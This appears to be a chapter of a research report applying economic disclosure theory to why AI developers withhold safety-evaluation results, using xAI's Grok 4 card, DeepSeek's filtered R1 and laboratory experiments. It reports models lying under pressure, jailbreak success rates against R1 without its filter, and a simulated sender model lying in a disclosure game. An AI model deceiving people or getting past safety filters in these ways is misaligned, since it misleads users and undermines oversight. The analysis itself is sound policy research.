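xAI did not publish a system card when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes the argument that followed. Critics claimed that xAI had done no safety testing. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, asked which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether a system card existed.

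Hendrycks advised the company and Marks worked for a competitor, so neither was disinterested. The dispute still resembles the situation Dye described, because outsiders could see the silence but disagreed about its cause. They also disagreed about q, which the theory assumes is the same for all buyers.

Hendrycks's statement resembles the leak in Ebert and Schneider's analysis. Anyone who believed him learned that xAI had results, but not what they were, so xAI could no longer pass as an untested developer with those people. According to the theory, a developer in this position is more likely to publish its results, and xAI did so about a month later.

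The card, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), is dated 20 August and reports tests of biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and deception. Some of the results were unflattering. One version of Grok 4 scored 71 per cent on questions about practical virology, on which human experts scored 22.1 per cent, and xAI named biology as the area of highest concern. In a test that pressures models to lie, Grok 4 lied in 43 per cent of cases. But xAI also reported that the model answered at most 1 per cent of the harmful requests in the company's own test set.

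In Dye's theory, a developer publishes a result only if it is better than buyers assume. These results may have met that condition if critics had assumed worse. But Smith notes that real managers disclose bad news more often than such theories can explain. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit if they stay silent. Either motive could have applied to xAI.

Another possible explanation for the timing is that xAI had not finished its tests by July. The card covers the versions of Grok 4 that were on sale in August and gives no dates for the tests, and Hendrycks did not say which evaluations he meant. If the tests were unfinished, xAI stayed silent in July partly because it did not yet have results to report.

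xAI may also have waited until it had a better result to show. According to the newsletter AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at launch. By August xAI was describing filters and instructions that made the model refuse harmful requests, and it relied on these when it judged the overall risk to be low. A card published in July might have shown similar knowledge of biology and much weaker protection. Dye's theory treats the score as fixed, but a developer can improve its safeguards, test again and publish the second result.

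The schedule may have had little to do with buyers. xAI published the card together with its risk management framework, which it had promised within three months of a draft and delivered after about six. It had also signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that included being transparent about risk assessments. The card mentions customers in the European Union, so European rules may also have played a part, though xAI does not cite any. Records of when the tests took place would help to separate these explanations, because they would show whether xAI withheld the same results at launch or did not run the tests until August.

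The first version of the card named the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as having tested the model and largely confirmed xAI's findings. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI removed this passage on 21 or 22 August without announcing it or changing the date on the card. The card still cited "third-party testing" to support its claim that Grok 4 was worse at cyberattacks than a human professional. The reason for the change is unclear. The removal made the claim harder to check, because a reader can ask a named tester whether a test took place.

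### Which evaluations can buyers assume a developer has run?

Dye's theory explains a lot of silence when q is low and very little when q is close to 100 per cent. Among ordinary companies, Smith finds that the theory suits a drug company's clinical trials, which produce verifiable results at times investors cannot predict. It suits earnings forecasts less well, since it is hard to see how a firm could know nothing useful about its own earnings. When managers plainly have the information, he considers disclosure costs a likelier explanation for their silence.

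Some AI evaluations now resemble earnings more than clinical trials, because buyers can be fairly sure that the developer has the result. For the largest American developers, q, the probability that the test was run, is probably near 100 per cent for standard benchmarks of biological knowledge and hacking skill. These benchmarks are ready-made sets of questions or tasks, which any company that can train a frontier model can easily afford to run. Many developers also have commercial reasons to measure skill in computer security. Z.ai, for example, published its CyberGym score as a mark of ability. And if a developer reported a biology result for its last model but reports none for the next, a buyer has little reason to think that it was unable to run the test.

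Tests of whether a model can automate AI research are harder to judge. In 2025, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with trying to evaluate this ability, and noted that xAI had said nothing about it. By June 2026 Meta had also reported such tests, but xAI still had not. So q may be high for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta and much lower for the rest of the industry, and a buyer who used one value of q for every company would misread the silence of some of them.

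For human uplift trials, q is probably low because they need volunteers, supervision and weeks of work. The Future of Life Institute found none in 2026. If one developer in ten ran such a trial, the threshold would be 48.7, and the chance that a silent developer was hiding a result would be 5 per cent. Silence would do a developer almost no harm, and buyers would be right to infer little from it.

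Developers occasionally say that they did not run a test. In the Grok 4 card, xAI states that it does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, because governments restrict the relevant information and monitor the materials. Buyers can't verify that xAI doesn't run these tests, but the stated reason makes the claim more believable than a bare denial.

These figures for q are judgements, because nobody keeps a public count of the tests that developers run but don't publish. The uncertainty is greatest for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which reported no dangerous-capability results. All three have the technical skill to run the standard benchmarks, but outsiders have little evidence of whether they did.

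## How much silence can the costs of publishing explain?

Verrecchia's 1983 model drops Dye's assumption that buyers are unsure whether the developer has run the evaluation. Buyers know that it has, but they also know that publishing the result would impose a cost on the developer, separate from any effect on their own view of the product. Verrecchia was thinking of information that competitors, shareholders or employees could use in ways that hurt the firm. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a set of teaching slides on the model, points out that silence can then mean either bad news or news that is good, but not good enough to justify the cost.

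### The threshold with a disclosure cost

Call the disclosure cost c. A developer with a score of x keeps x − c if it publishes and gets the price of silence if it does not. At the disclosure threshold t the two are equal, and the price of silence is the average score below t:

t − c = E[x | x < t].

With evenly spread scores, this becomes t − c = t/2, so

t = 2c.

A cost of 10 therefore silences the worst fifth of developers. A silent developer gets 10, the true average of the scores between 0 and 20. A developer with a score of 25 publishes and keeps 15. One with a score of 15 would keep only 5 by publishing, so it stays silent and gets 10.

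| Disclosure cost (c) | Disclosure threshold (t) | Price of silence | Cost paid, averaged over all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

Nobody publishes if the cost is 50 or more. Smith gives the general rule that disclosure stops once the cost is at least the difference between the best possible score and the average score. Verrecchia assumed a bell curve, which has no best possible score, so in his version some results are always good enough to publish.

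Buyers judge silence correctly in every row of the table. They draw milder conclusions from it than they would under the unraveling argument, because they know that some developers stay silent only to avoid the cost of publishing. Costs can keep even developers with above-average results from publishing, which Dye-style uncertainty cannot do; for example, at a cost of 30, a developer with a score of 55 stays silent.

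Publishing moves money from developers with poor scores to those with good ones, but developers as a group gain nothing from it. At a cost of 10, 80 developers in 100 publish and pay 10 each, yet the average price across all 100 is still 50, the same as if none published. Smith concludes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose, although society may still gain if other people can use the information.

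When scores take only a few separate values, the same publishing cost can lead to two different outcomes. Suppose the five developers have scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and publishing costs 15. If buyers assume that only the developer with 10 stays silent, the developer with 30 publishes, because it keeps 15 after the cost and would get 10 by staying silent. If buyers assume that the two lowest developers both stay silent, silence is worth 20, the average of their scores, and the developer with 30 stays silent. In each case, the buyers' assumption turns out to be correct. The two lowest developers earn more in the second case and the other three earn the same, which illustrates Smith's proof that no firm does worse in the equilibrium with less disclosure. An industry's usual level of disclosure could therefore persist only because buyers expect it.

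Developers also gain less from publishing the results of crude safety tests, so a modest cost keeps more of them silent. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites a later result of Verrecchia's that more precise information lowers the threshold for publishing, because withholding it does a firm more harm. Suppose an evaluation is so rough that buyers treat a score of 80 as a 65 and a score of 20 as a 35, moving only half as far from the average as the score itself. At a cost of 10, the threshold is then 40 instead of 20.

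A developer may also have some results that are costly to publish and others that are not. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) uses this situation to explain why managers disclose selectively. Suppose that a developer has one result on bias, which is free to publish, and an unrelated one on biological weapons, which costs 10 to publish. If buyers know that both results exist, the developer includes the bias result in its system card however poor it is, but includes the biology result only if it is above 20.

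### Which costs grow as the result gets worse?

According to Smith, critics often object that the cost of disclosure in Verrecchia's model does not depend on the firm's value. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) drops this assumption and lets the cost rise with how much the manager knows that investors do not.

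For safety results, the obvious case is a cost that rises as the score falls. Suppose that publishing a score of 100 costs nothing, publishing a score of 0 costs 20, and the cost changes steadily in between, so that it averages 10 across all scores. Developers then stay silent below a score of 28.6, compared with 20 for a fixed cost of 10. This threshold depends only on the cost of publishing that score, which is 14.3. Among the developers that do publish, the average cost is about 7. A cost that rises as scores fall can therefore hide more results than a fixed one, yet look smaller to anyone who studies only the companies that publish. However steep it is, it cannot silence everyone, because the developers with the best scores face almost no cost.

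Staff time and delay are close to a fixed cost. Whether the score is 10 or 90, someone has to write up the results, check them and get legal approval, and a launch may have to wait. The cost of running the evaluation does not count as a cost of publishing, because the developer has already paid it by the time it decides whether to publish.

Publishing a safety result helps attackers more when the result is worse. An attacker learns very little from a report that a model resists every known attack. But if the report shows that the model gives working advice on a pathogen, the attacker learns which model to use and could find the advice itself in the transcripts.

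**Legal exposure** should grow as well, since a bad result could later serve as evidence that the developer knew of a danger. The best evidence that legal risk affects what AI companies disclose comes from training data. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, found that companies earned only 7 per cent of the available points for giving outsiders access to their data, down from 20 per cent six months earlier. They put this down to the risk of liability if the data contained copyrighted, private or illegal material. But the share for computing power rose from 17 to 51 per cent, even though they thought that disclosing its environmental impact could also bring legal liability. It is less certain that legal risk discourages companies from publishing safety results, because a company that hid a known danger might fare worse in court than one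 that published it.

**Hostile publicity** counts as a disclosure cost only when it harms the developer beyond lowering the model's price. If buyers read a bad result and pay less, the price already includes that loss, and adding it to the disclosure cost would count it twice. The disclosure cost does include the harm from a campaign against the developer that published while silent rivals escape attention. This cost grows as results worsen.

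**Political displeasure** may begin abruptly below a certain score. Suppose that officials ignore scores of 40 or more but impose a penalty worth 30 on any developer that publishes a lower one. Developers at 40 or above publish without penalty. Those below 40 stay silent and get 20, because even a developer with 39 would keep only 9 by publishing.

The cost of **helping competitors** can instead grow as the result improves. Smith distinguishes news that is good for one firm alone from news that is good for the whole industry. A developer gladly publishes a score showing that its model is safer than others, but has more reason to hesitate if the report shows rivals how to achieve the same score. A commenter on *on closed door ai safety research*, a LessWrong post, suggests that laboratories hold back work on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people struggle to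 check) because it also helps make models more capable. The post expresses confidence that leading laboratories keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why. The risk of helping competitors is a reason to withhold methods, but a score alone reveals much less.

Some results appeal to customers but worry governments. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which a third party may act against a firm that reports very good news, so the firm sometimes discloses only moderate results. An AI developer could similarly withhold evidence that its model is very good at finding software weaknesses if that skill would attract both buyers and restrictions.

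Disclosure costs also change over time. Zhu notes that when the cost falls, the threshold falls too, which could explain why some news comes out late. For example, publishing an attack does less harm once the developer has repaired the weakness it exposed. If the cost fell from 20 to 10, developers would publish the scores between 20 and 40 that they had withheld.

### DeepSeek's unpublished evaluation

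DeepSeek had published no dangerous-capability results by June 2026, but there is some evidence that it had them. According to Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, the South China Morning Post reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had quietly completed a frontier-risk evaluation, a test for severe dangers from the most advanced models. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and could not give the evaluation's scope or date. DeepSeek did not comment. Verrecchia's account fits buyers who believe the report, while Dye's still fits those who doubt it.

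According to experts cited by Chang and Hsiao, the Chinese authorities are alert to threats from AI, so companies keep quiet to protect market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which she said publish risk assessments partly because doing so helps them raise money.

This explanation combines two motives, but only trouble with officials would be a disclosure cost in Verrecchia's sense. If buyers knew that publishing would cost DeepSeek 40 and an American rival 5, and neither company published, they would value DeepSeek's model at 40 and the rival's at 5. Market confidence consists of what buyers and investors conclude about the model, so silence damages it too if they read silence sceptically. A company can protect confidence by saying nothing only if its audience does not know that it has a result, or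 does not infer from its silence that the result is bad.

In the same month, DeepSeek published unflattering results of another kind. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rated the inherent safety of the company's R1 model as "moderate" in their *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company responded to the journal's reviewers by adding details about safety that were missing from its January report on R1.

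The full safety report in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers the model with and without an outside filter. The filter flags conversations in which a user's question matches a list of keywords, and a second DeepSeek model then reviews them and decides whether to withdraw the answer. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English on discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the answers. It then combined questions like these with 2,232 jailbreaks, instructions meant to get a model past its safety training.

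| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The comparison is unequal because the figures for the American models include whatever filters their developers use. R1's figure with the filter is low partly because it rejected 87 per cent of the jailbreak questions. But anyone can download R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for free and without DeepSeek's filter, so 85.9 per cent is the more relevant figure for someone who runs the model without adding safeguards. DeepSeek also published the instructions it gives to the reviewing model, which could help an attacker get round the filter.

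*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* calls the evaluation thorough but objects that all the tests were static, while real attackers adapt. The safety report also gives no results for frontier risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. If the newspaper's sources were right, DeepSeek published one kind of safety result and withheld another.

Dye's 1986 theory of selective disclosure fits this pattern if frontier-risk results are costly for DeepSeek to publish and the results it did publish are not. It is harder to show that official caution in China explains the difference. The published tests include questions about crime, on which R1 without its filter gave unsafe answers 28.9 per cent of the time, and officials might have disliked that figure too. Frontier risk is not a forbidden subject in China either. Chang and Hsiao report that the country's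 internet regulator had just updated a safety framework that warns of AI escaping human control, and that researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had raised the concern that DeepSeek's own models might copy themselves to other machines. Officials may still treat a company that admits to such a danger in its own product more harshly than a regulator or laboratory that discusses it. Chinese politics also cannot explain why Mistral, a French company, is silent.

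Demand may explain more of the difference. *Nature*'s reviewers asked about safety, and publication was a reward for answering. There is no public record of anyone with similar influence asking DeepSeek for its frontier-risk results.

### Would a shorter report cost less?

Fixed costs are a weak explanation for gaps in a system card that a developer is publishing anyway. Suppose preparing the card costs 8 points but adding one more row costs only 0.5. If buyers valued that row's result on the usual scale, the threshold for including it would be 1, and developers would leave out only the worst 1 per cent of results. The staff time needed to add a row can hardly explain why xAI's card for Grok 4.1 had none for AI research.

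The cost of publishing is not much better at explaining why some companies publish no risk results at all. Suppose the nine companies without a point for risk evaluations in the 2025 transparency index all had results, and only disclosure costs kept them quiet. With t at about 69, the disclosure cost c would have to be about 35. That is more than a third of the difference in value between the least safe model and the safest, and more than it costs to write a few pages.

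Developers can also publish a score without the material that would help an attacker. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) reported how often attacks succeeded but reserved the prompts and code for trusted researchers and authorised auditors.

The 2024 transparency index offers more direct evidence that developers could end much of their silence at little cost. Bommasani and colleagues asked 19 developers to report on 100 indicators, and 14 agreed. On average, these developers released previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators, which raised their average score by 14.2 points. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for about half of their points. During the process, AI21 Labs published its first model card for the model being assessed. If publishing this information had been very costly, a request from academics would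 probably not have been enough to get developers to do it.

Besides revealing the cost of publishing, however, the request raised the benefit, because disclosing more would improve a developer's place in a public ranking. The five developers that declined may have faced higher costs than the rest. Most of the 100 indicators have nothing to do with safety results, and OpenAI's only new disclosure was about detecting text and images made by AI. Bommasani and colleagues found very little progress on evaluations of safeguards, where a cost that rises as results get worse would be expected to matter.

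Defenders of the cost explanation can reply that hazard and liability come from the particular result, however short the report. A line stating that a model helped novices grow a dangerous virus takes a minute to write, but it could attract attackers, start a lawsuit or lead a regulator to intervene. Leaving out the prompts would not prevent the lawsuit or the intervention. For that line c might be 30, even if c is close to zero for every other line in the card.

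With this reply, the theory still applies to the worst results in the most dangerous fields, but Meta and xAI have published results of roughly that kind, for Muse Spark without safeguards and for Grok 4 in virology. Both companies were able to add that safeguards had reduced the risk, which probably lowered the cost of publishing. A developer with a bad result and no effective safeguard could not say this, and outsiders would not know how many such results exist.

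Smith cites research showing that American firms often black out parts of the contracts they have to file with the financial regulator, which lets them withhold costly facts without hiding that those facts exist. An AI developer could likewise say that it ran an evaluation but withhold the result as too hazardous. If buyers already knew about the test, as Verrecchia assumed, saying this would cost the developer nothing. A developer that hides even the existence of the test is probably also relying on buyers' uncertainty about whether it ran one, because sceptical buyers would pay less if it admitted to the test without giving a score.

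## What happens when buyers do not read silence as bad news?

A naive buyer treats silence as uninformative. On the 0 to 100 scale, he values a silent developer at 50, the average of all scores, even though the developers with good scores have already published theirs. He is otherwise well informed. He knows that the developer ran the evaluation and could have published the result for free, and he takes published scores at face value.

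Other buyers may pay a lot for a silent developer's model without making this mistake. In Dye's theory, buyers pay more because some silent developers have no result to disclose, and on average the price is right. Montero and Sheth, in *Naivety about hidden information*, cite a 2019 British survey about restaurants that do not display a hygiene rating. In the survey, 62 per cent of respondents associated a missing sticker with poor hygiene, but 17 per cent thought nobody had inspected the business. The 17 per cent may be wrong about how often businesses go uninspected, but they are not naive in the sense used here.

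Buyers can also reasonably assume average quality when the seller did not choose to be silent. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) models a market for AI products in which, under one set of rules, buyers receive no information about any product and can rely only on the average quality they have learned to expect.

Inattentive buyers miss published results as well, so they would pay 50 for a developer that had published a 90. Indifferent buyers pay the same whatever the score. Neither group stops unraveling as long as some other buyers are attentive. Suppose 80 per cent of buyers never look at safety results and the other 20 per cent are fully sceptical. Only the sceptics affect a developer's decision to publish, so unraveling is still complete if disclosure is free. But publishing now earns the developer much less, so a small disclosure cost keeps more scores hidden.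 At a cost of 5, developers hide scores below 10 if every buyer is sceptical, and scores below 50 if only a fifth are.

### The threshold with naive buyers

Let n be the share of naive buyers, and suppose that the price is the average of what all buyers think the model is worth. Naive buyers value silence at 50. The others value it correctly, at t/2, the average score of the silent developers. A developer at the disclosure threshold earns the same either way, so

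t = 50n + (1 − n) × t/2,

which gives

t = 100n / (1 + n).

| Naive buyers (n) | Disclosure threshold (t) and price of silence | True average of silent developers | Average price across all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 4.5 | 50.4 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 16.7 | 55.6 |
| 100% | 50 | 25 | 62.5 |

If half of all buyers are naive, developers with scores below 33.3 stay silent. Naive buyers think these models are worth 50, the others think they are worth 16.7, and the price settles at 33.3. Silent developers' models therefore sell for twice what they are worth on average, and the same ratio holds for any share of naive buyers above zero.

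The threshold of 33.3 is the same as in Dye's theory when q, the share of developers who have run the evaluation, is 75 per cent. More generally, a share n of naive buyers leads developers to hide the same range of scores as Dye-style uncertainty does when √(1 − q) = n. The published scores alone therefore cannot show which of the two is at work, but the hidden scores could. Under Dye's theory, buyers overpay for some silent models and underpay for others, and these errors cancel out. Nothing offsets the overpayment by naive buyers, so silent models turn out worse on average than buyers had paid for.

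Developers as a group also gain from naive buyers, whereas disclosure costs leave them worse off. When half of buyers are naive, the average price across all developers rises from 50 to 55.6. Developers would lose that extra 5.6 if they taught their customers to be suspicious of silence.

Even if every buyer is naive, the threshold cannot rise above 50, because a developer with an above-average score always gains by publishing it. If naive buyers were the only reason to hide a result, at most half of the companies with results would hide them. In the 2025 transparency index, only four companies published risk evaluations at release and nine did not, so buyers' naivety alone could explain the silence of at most four of those nine. The other five would have had no result, or another reason to keep it private.

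The formula depends on how developers set prices. It also works if a developer negotiates separately with each buyer, because its average income is the same. If a silent developer must charge everyone the same price, it earns most by charging 50 and selling only to naive buyers, while sceptics buy elsewhere. With half of buyers naive, it then earns 25 per potential customer, and the threshold falls from 33.3 to 25.

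### Theories of the naive buyer

One explanation of naivety is the "cursed equilibrium" that Eyster and Rabin proposed in 2005, in which people notice what others do but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. A fully cursed buyer sees that many developers are silent but doesn't connect this with their scores, while a partly cursed buyer gives the connection too little weight. If every buyer is half cursed, and so values silence halfway between 50 and the truth, the threshold is the same as when half are fully naive.

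Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer offered another explanation in 2008, coarse thinking. People apply impressions from one situation to others that seem similar, which can make silence more persuasive than it should be. For example, someone used to buying office software might not find it odd that an AI supplier never mentions biological weapons.

In Hirshleifer and Teoh's 2003 model of financial reporting, investors may misread what a firm leaves out and overlook what it publishes. In the same year, Fishman and Hagerty considered buyers who cannot understand a disclosure. If too few customers understand the information, a seller may not provide it. This could easily apply to safety results, since few of the companies that buy AI models employ anyone who can judge a score on a test of practical virology.

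Milgrom and Roberts suggested a remedy in 1986: competition between informed parties with opposing interests. If a developer hides a score of 20 and a rival can prove it, the rival will reveal it, and even the most naive buyer will learn the score. But the rival has to know the result. In the dispute over Grok 4, Samuel Marks of Anthropic could only ask which tests xAI had run. Rivals may also stay quiet if their own results are just as bad.

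### The secret-number experiment

The most direct evidence of naivety comes from a laboratory experiment by Jin and colleagues (2021). Their 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds of a game at Harvard Business School. In each round, a computer paired a sender with a receiver and gave the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or not report it. The receiver then guessed the number and could guess in half-points.

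The receiver earned more the closer the guess was to the secret number, while the sender earned more the higher the guess was. If the number was 1 and the receiver guessed it exactly, the receiver earned 110 points and the sender lost 29. Reporting cost nothing, and receivers knew that a blank screen always meant the sender had chosen not to report, so neither disclosure costs nor Dye-style uncertainty could explain any silence. If unraveling worked fully, senders would report every number from 2 upwards, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw a blank.

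Senders reported a 4 or a 5 over 90 per cent of the time and a 3 over 80 per cent of the time, but they reported a 2 44.5 per cent of the time and a 1 11.0 per cent of the time. Jin and colleagues ran three versions of the game. In the first, players kept the same role throughout and got no feedback between rounds. In the second, roles changed at random, again without feedback. In the third, roles changed and both players saw the secret number and the guess after every round.

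| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Overestimate, all rounds | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Overestimate, last 15 rounds | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Receivers were far from fully naive, since a fully naive receiver would have guessed 3. If the average guess is a mix of 3 and the true average, the naive share is about 40 per cent without feedback and 16 per cent with it. On the 0 to 100 scale, those shares would give thresholds of roughly 29 and 14.

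These figures are rough because some wrong guesses may have had causes other than naivety. After allowing for confusion and kindness towards the sender, Jin and colleagues estimated the naive share at between 4 and 59 per cent with fixed roles and no feedback, and between 0 and 14 per cent with feedback. The ranges are wide partly because players could guess only in steps of a half. When the researchers estimated each person's naivety separately, most people appeared either almost fully naive or hardly naive at all, which is close to the mix of buyers the formula assumes.

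Senders hid low numbers because they understood that it benefited them. Those with fixed roles believed that receivers guessed 2.27 on average after a blank, and the actual average was 2.24. In all three versions, more than 85 per cent of senders' decisions were consistent with their beliefs about receivers.

Receivers knew less about senders. They thought that senders with a 2 reported it about 27 to 32 per cent of the time, when the real figure was 42 to 50 per cent. They also underestimated how often senders reported 3s, so they overestimated how many of the hidden numbers were middling. Players who switched between roles likewise exploited silence as senders and misjudged it as receivers. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder because receivers must imagine what a sender would have done with each possible number.

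Jin and colleagues also tested other explanations. Some participants made one more decision for ten times the usual payment, and receivers' losses from bad guesses stayed about the same. With ten possible secret numbers instead of five, 84 new participants guessed 3.42 on average after silence, against a true average of 2.62. The appendix reports that another 212 people at New York University overestimated by 0.45 on average, almost the same as at Harvard.

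Caution explains little of why the guesses were high. A middling guess limits the size of any mistake, but according to a calculation in the appendix, a fairly risk-averse player should guess only about 0.05 higher than a risk-neutral one. Kindness to senders does not explain the guesses either. When 26 of the New York participants guessed again with no sender's earnings at stake, their guesses rose slightly instead of falling, though a difference that small could be chance.

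### Do other experiments agree?

Montero and Sheth repeated the experiment at the University of Nottingham with 303 participants, fixed roles and no feedback. They paired each sender with two receivers and paid people for accurate beliefs as well as accurate guesses. When senders stayed silent, receivers guessed 2.26 on average, but the true average was 1.96.

They then tried two changes that might make the inference easier. In one version, the two receivers could discuss the number for up to a minute before guessing. In the other, the sender played a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating, and the receivers played customers. Guesses after silence were 2.23 with discussion and 2.19 with the restaurant story, and neither differed significantly from the original version. Receivers guessed 0.08 lower for each extra correct answer on a short reasoning test.

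Montero and Sheth disagree with Jin and colleagues about the senders. In Montero and Sheth's experiment, only 63 to 69 per cent of senders with a 3 reported it, although receivers guessed about 2.2 after silence, so reporting would have earned the sender more. The silent senders' mistake also made the receivers' mistake smaller, because it raised the average of the hidden numbers.

In a 2015 experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, participants played workers who could disclose information to an employer. A computer following a fixed rule played the employer, so the receiver could not be naive. Workers still disclosed less than full unraveling would require. This too suggests that some of the silence in these experiments comes from senders who do not follow the unraveling logic. Such senders may be less common among companies with lawyers and marketing departments than among students.

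Some earlier experiments came close to unraveling. In 1989, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey had buyers bid against each other for items whose quality the seller could disclose or hide. Both the prices and the quality of the undisclosed items unraveled. In 1999, Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz found that sellers' reports converged on the theoretical prediction in a market where the buyer named a price and the seller could refuse it. Jin and colleagues argue that other biases can affect disclosure in auctions, so their game is a cleaner test of how people interpret silence. But it is also less like a real market, where buyers compete and sellers can refuse an offer. Naivety could be common among individuals and still have a smaller effect on prices in some kinds of market.

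Real developers have more than one result to disclose, and two experiments come closer to that situation. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders had either one or two attributes they could disclose. Those with two disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a sender who revealed one attribute and withheld the other, but receivers did not become more suspicious. If developers make the same mistake about their customers, a system card may include some poor results whose absence readers would not have noticed.

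Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied senders who choose which pieces of evidence to show from a larger collection, as a developer does when it compiles a system card. Their results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. However, this differs from testing whether people read complete silence as bad news. People could also respond to selection in the predicted direction while still underestimating how selective the evidence is.

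### Language models as buyers

Companies have begun to use AI models to screen job applications and insurance claims, and could use them to compare suppliers' system cards. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) tested how such models deal with missing information. They had five language models play both sender and receiver in simulated job applications, insurance claims and used-car sales. The sender described something with 12 or 24 attributes and could leave out any of them. The receiver could check a few of the sender's statements and then had to estimate every attribute.

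One measure, called pessimism, is how far below the average a receiver places the attributes that the sender left out, weighted by their importance. A fully naive receiver would score zero. With 12 attributes, the five models scored between 0.03 and 0.10, so they were slightly suspicious. With 24 attributes, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini scored within 0.02 of zero, even though senders were leaving out much more.

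These models are not necessarily naive. Senders paid a small cost for each claim, so they sometimes had an innocent reason to leave something out. The attributes were also correlated, so a receiver could sensibly estimate a missing one from the others. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at reading silence as bad news.

In a follow-up test that is harder to explain away, Mahmud and colleagues had Grok 4.1 Fast play the sender and GPT-5 mini the receiver, and varied how easily the receiver could verify claims. When the receiver could see the truth of anything the sender disclosed, the sender mostly stopped lying and disclosed only favourable attributes. Omissions deserve the most suspicion in this setting, yet GPT-5 mini's inferences about them were less pessimistic than when the sender could lie freely. Its pessimism seems to have been a response to lies more than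 to silence.

### Why feedback matters so much

Feedback after every round reduced naivety more than anything else researchers tried in these experiments. Receivers who got it overestimated hidden numbers by about 0.3 in the first 15 rounds and by almost nothing in the last 15. Jin and colleagues found that receivers who learned they had guessed too high guessed lower the next time they saw a blank. Senders responded by disclosing more. Without feedback, players with fixed roles were no better at the end than at the beginning.

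General statistics were much less useful. After the 45 rounds, 210 participants saw how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number, which was enough to work out the average hidden number exactly. They then played five more rounds, and their guesses after silence did not improve. In an earlier VoxEU column, the same researchers said this kind of summary did help and recommended it to policymakers, but the later version of the study does not support that. An index of AI transparency gives buyers even less information, because it cannot show what the silent companies are hiding.

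Jin and colleagues expect buyers to learn about qualities they notice every time they use a product, such as whether a cereal is crunchy, but much less about the fat in a salad dressing or the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. AI models have both kinds of quality. A company that buys a model to write software soon finds out whether the code works. If the same model had done badly on an undisclosed test of help with biological weapons, the company would not learn this from daily use. Any harm would probably fall on someone else, and investigators might never trace it to the model. After years without an incident, the buyer might even conclude that the silence had been harmless.

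Buyers would discover some hidden safety problems sooner than others. If a developer hid that its model often gives abusive answers, a company using it to talk to customers would hear about it from them. Buyers are therefore likely to stay naive longest about rare and severe harms, which are the subject of dangerous-capability evaluations.

Buyers could learn much more slowly than the participants in the experiment. In the version with feedback, each participant saw a blank as receiver about seven or eight times and learned the hidden number each time. Suppose a company chooses an AI model twice a year, always faces a silent developer, and later learns the hidden result in one case out of five. It would need roughly 19 years to learn as many hidden results, and by then the models and evaluations would have changed many times.

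Buyers can occasionally check their guesses, as when xAI published its system card for Grok 4 late. That feedback was imperfect because xAI may not have had the same results at launch. Outside researchers can also provide feedback by rerunning a test, if the buyer remembers that the developer said nothing about that test.

According to VoxEU, telling every customer the true quality after a purchase works in the laboratory but would cost too much in most real markets. An organisation that buys many AI models, or advises many buyers, could spread that cost and learn faster than a single customer. But what it learned from one kind of evaluation might not help with another. In a 2018 experiment by Li and Schipper, participants who had learned to play a disclosure game with one set of possible values had trouble applying what they had learned when the set changed.

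## Do buyers of AI notice missing safety results, and do they care?

The laboratory participants who overrated silent senders were guessing numbers for small payments. Economists have also studied sellers' silence in markets where people spend their own money, such as salad dressing, films and restaurant meals.

### Silence in other markets

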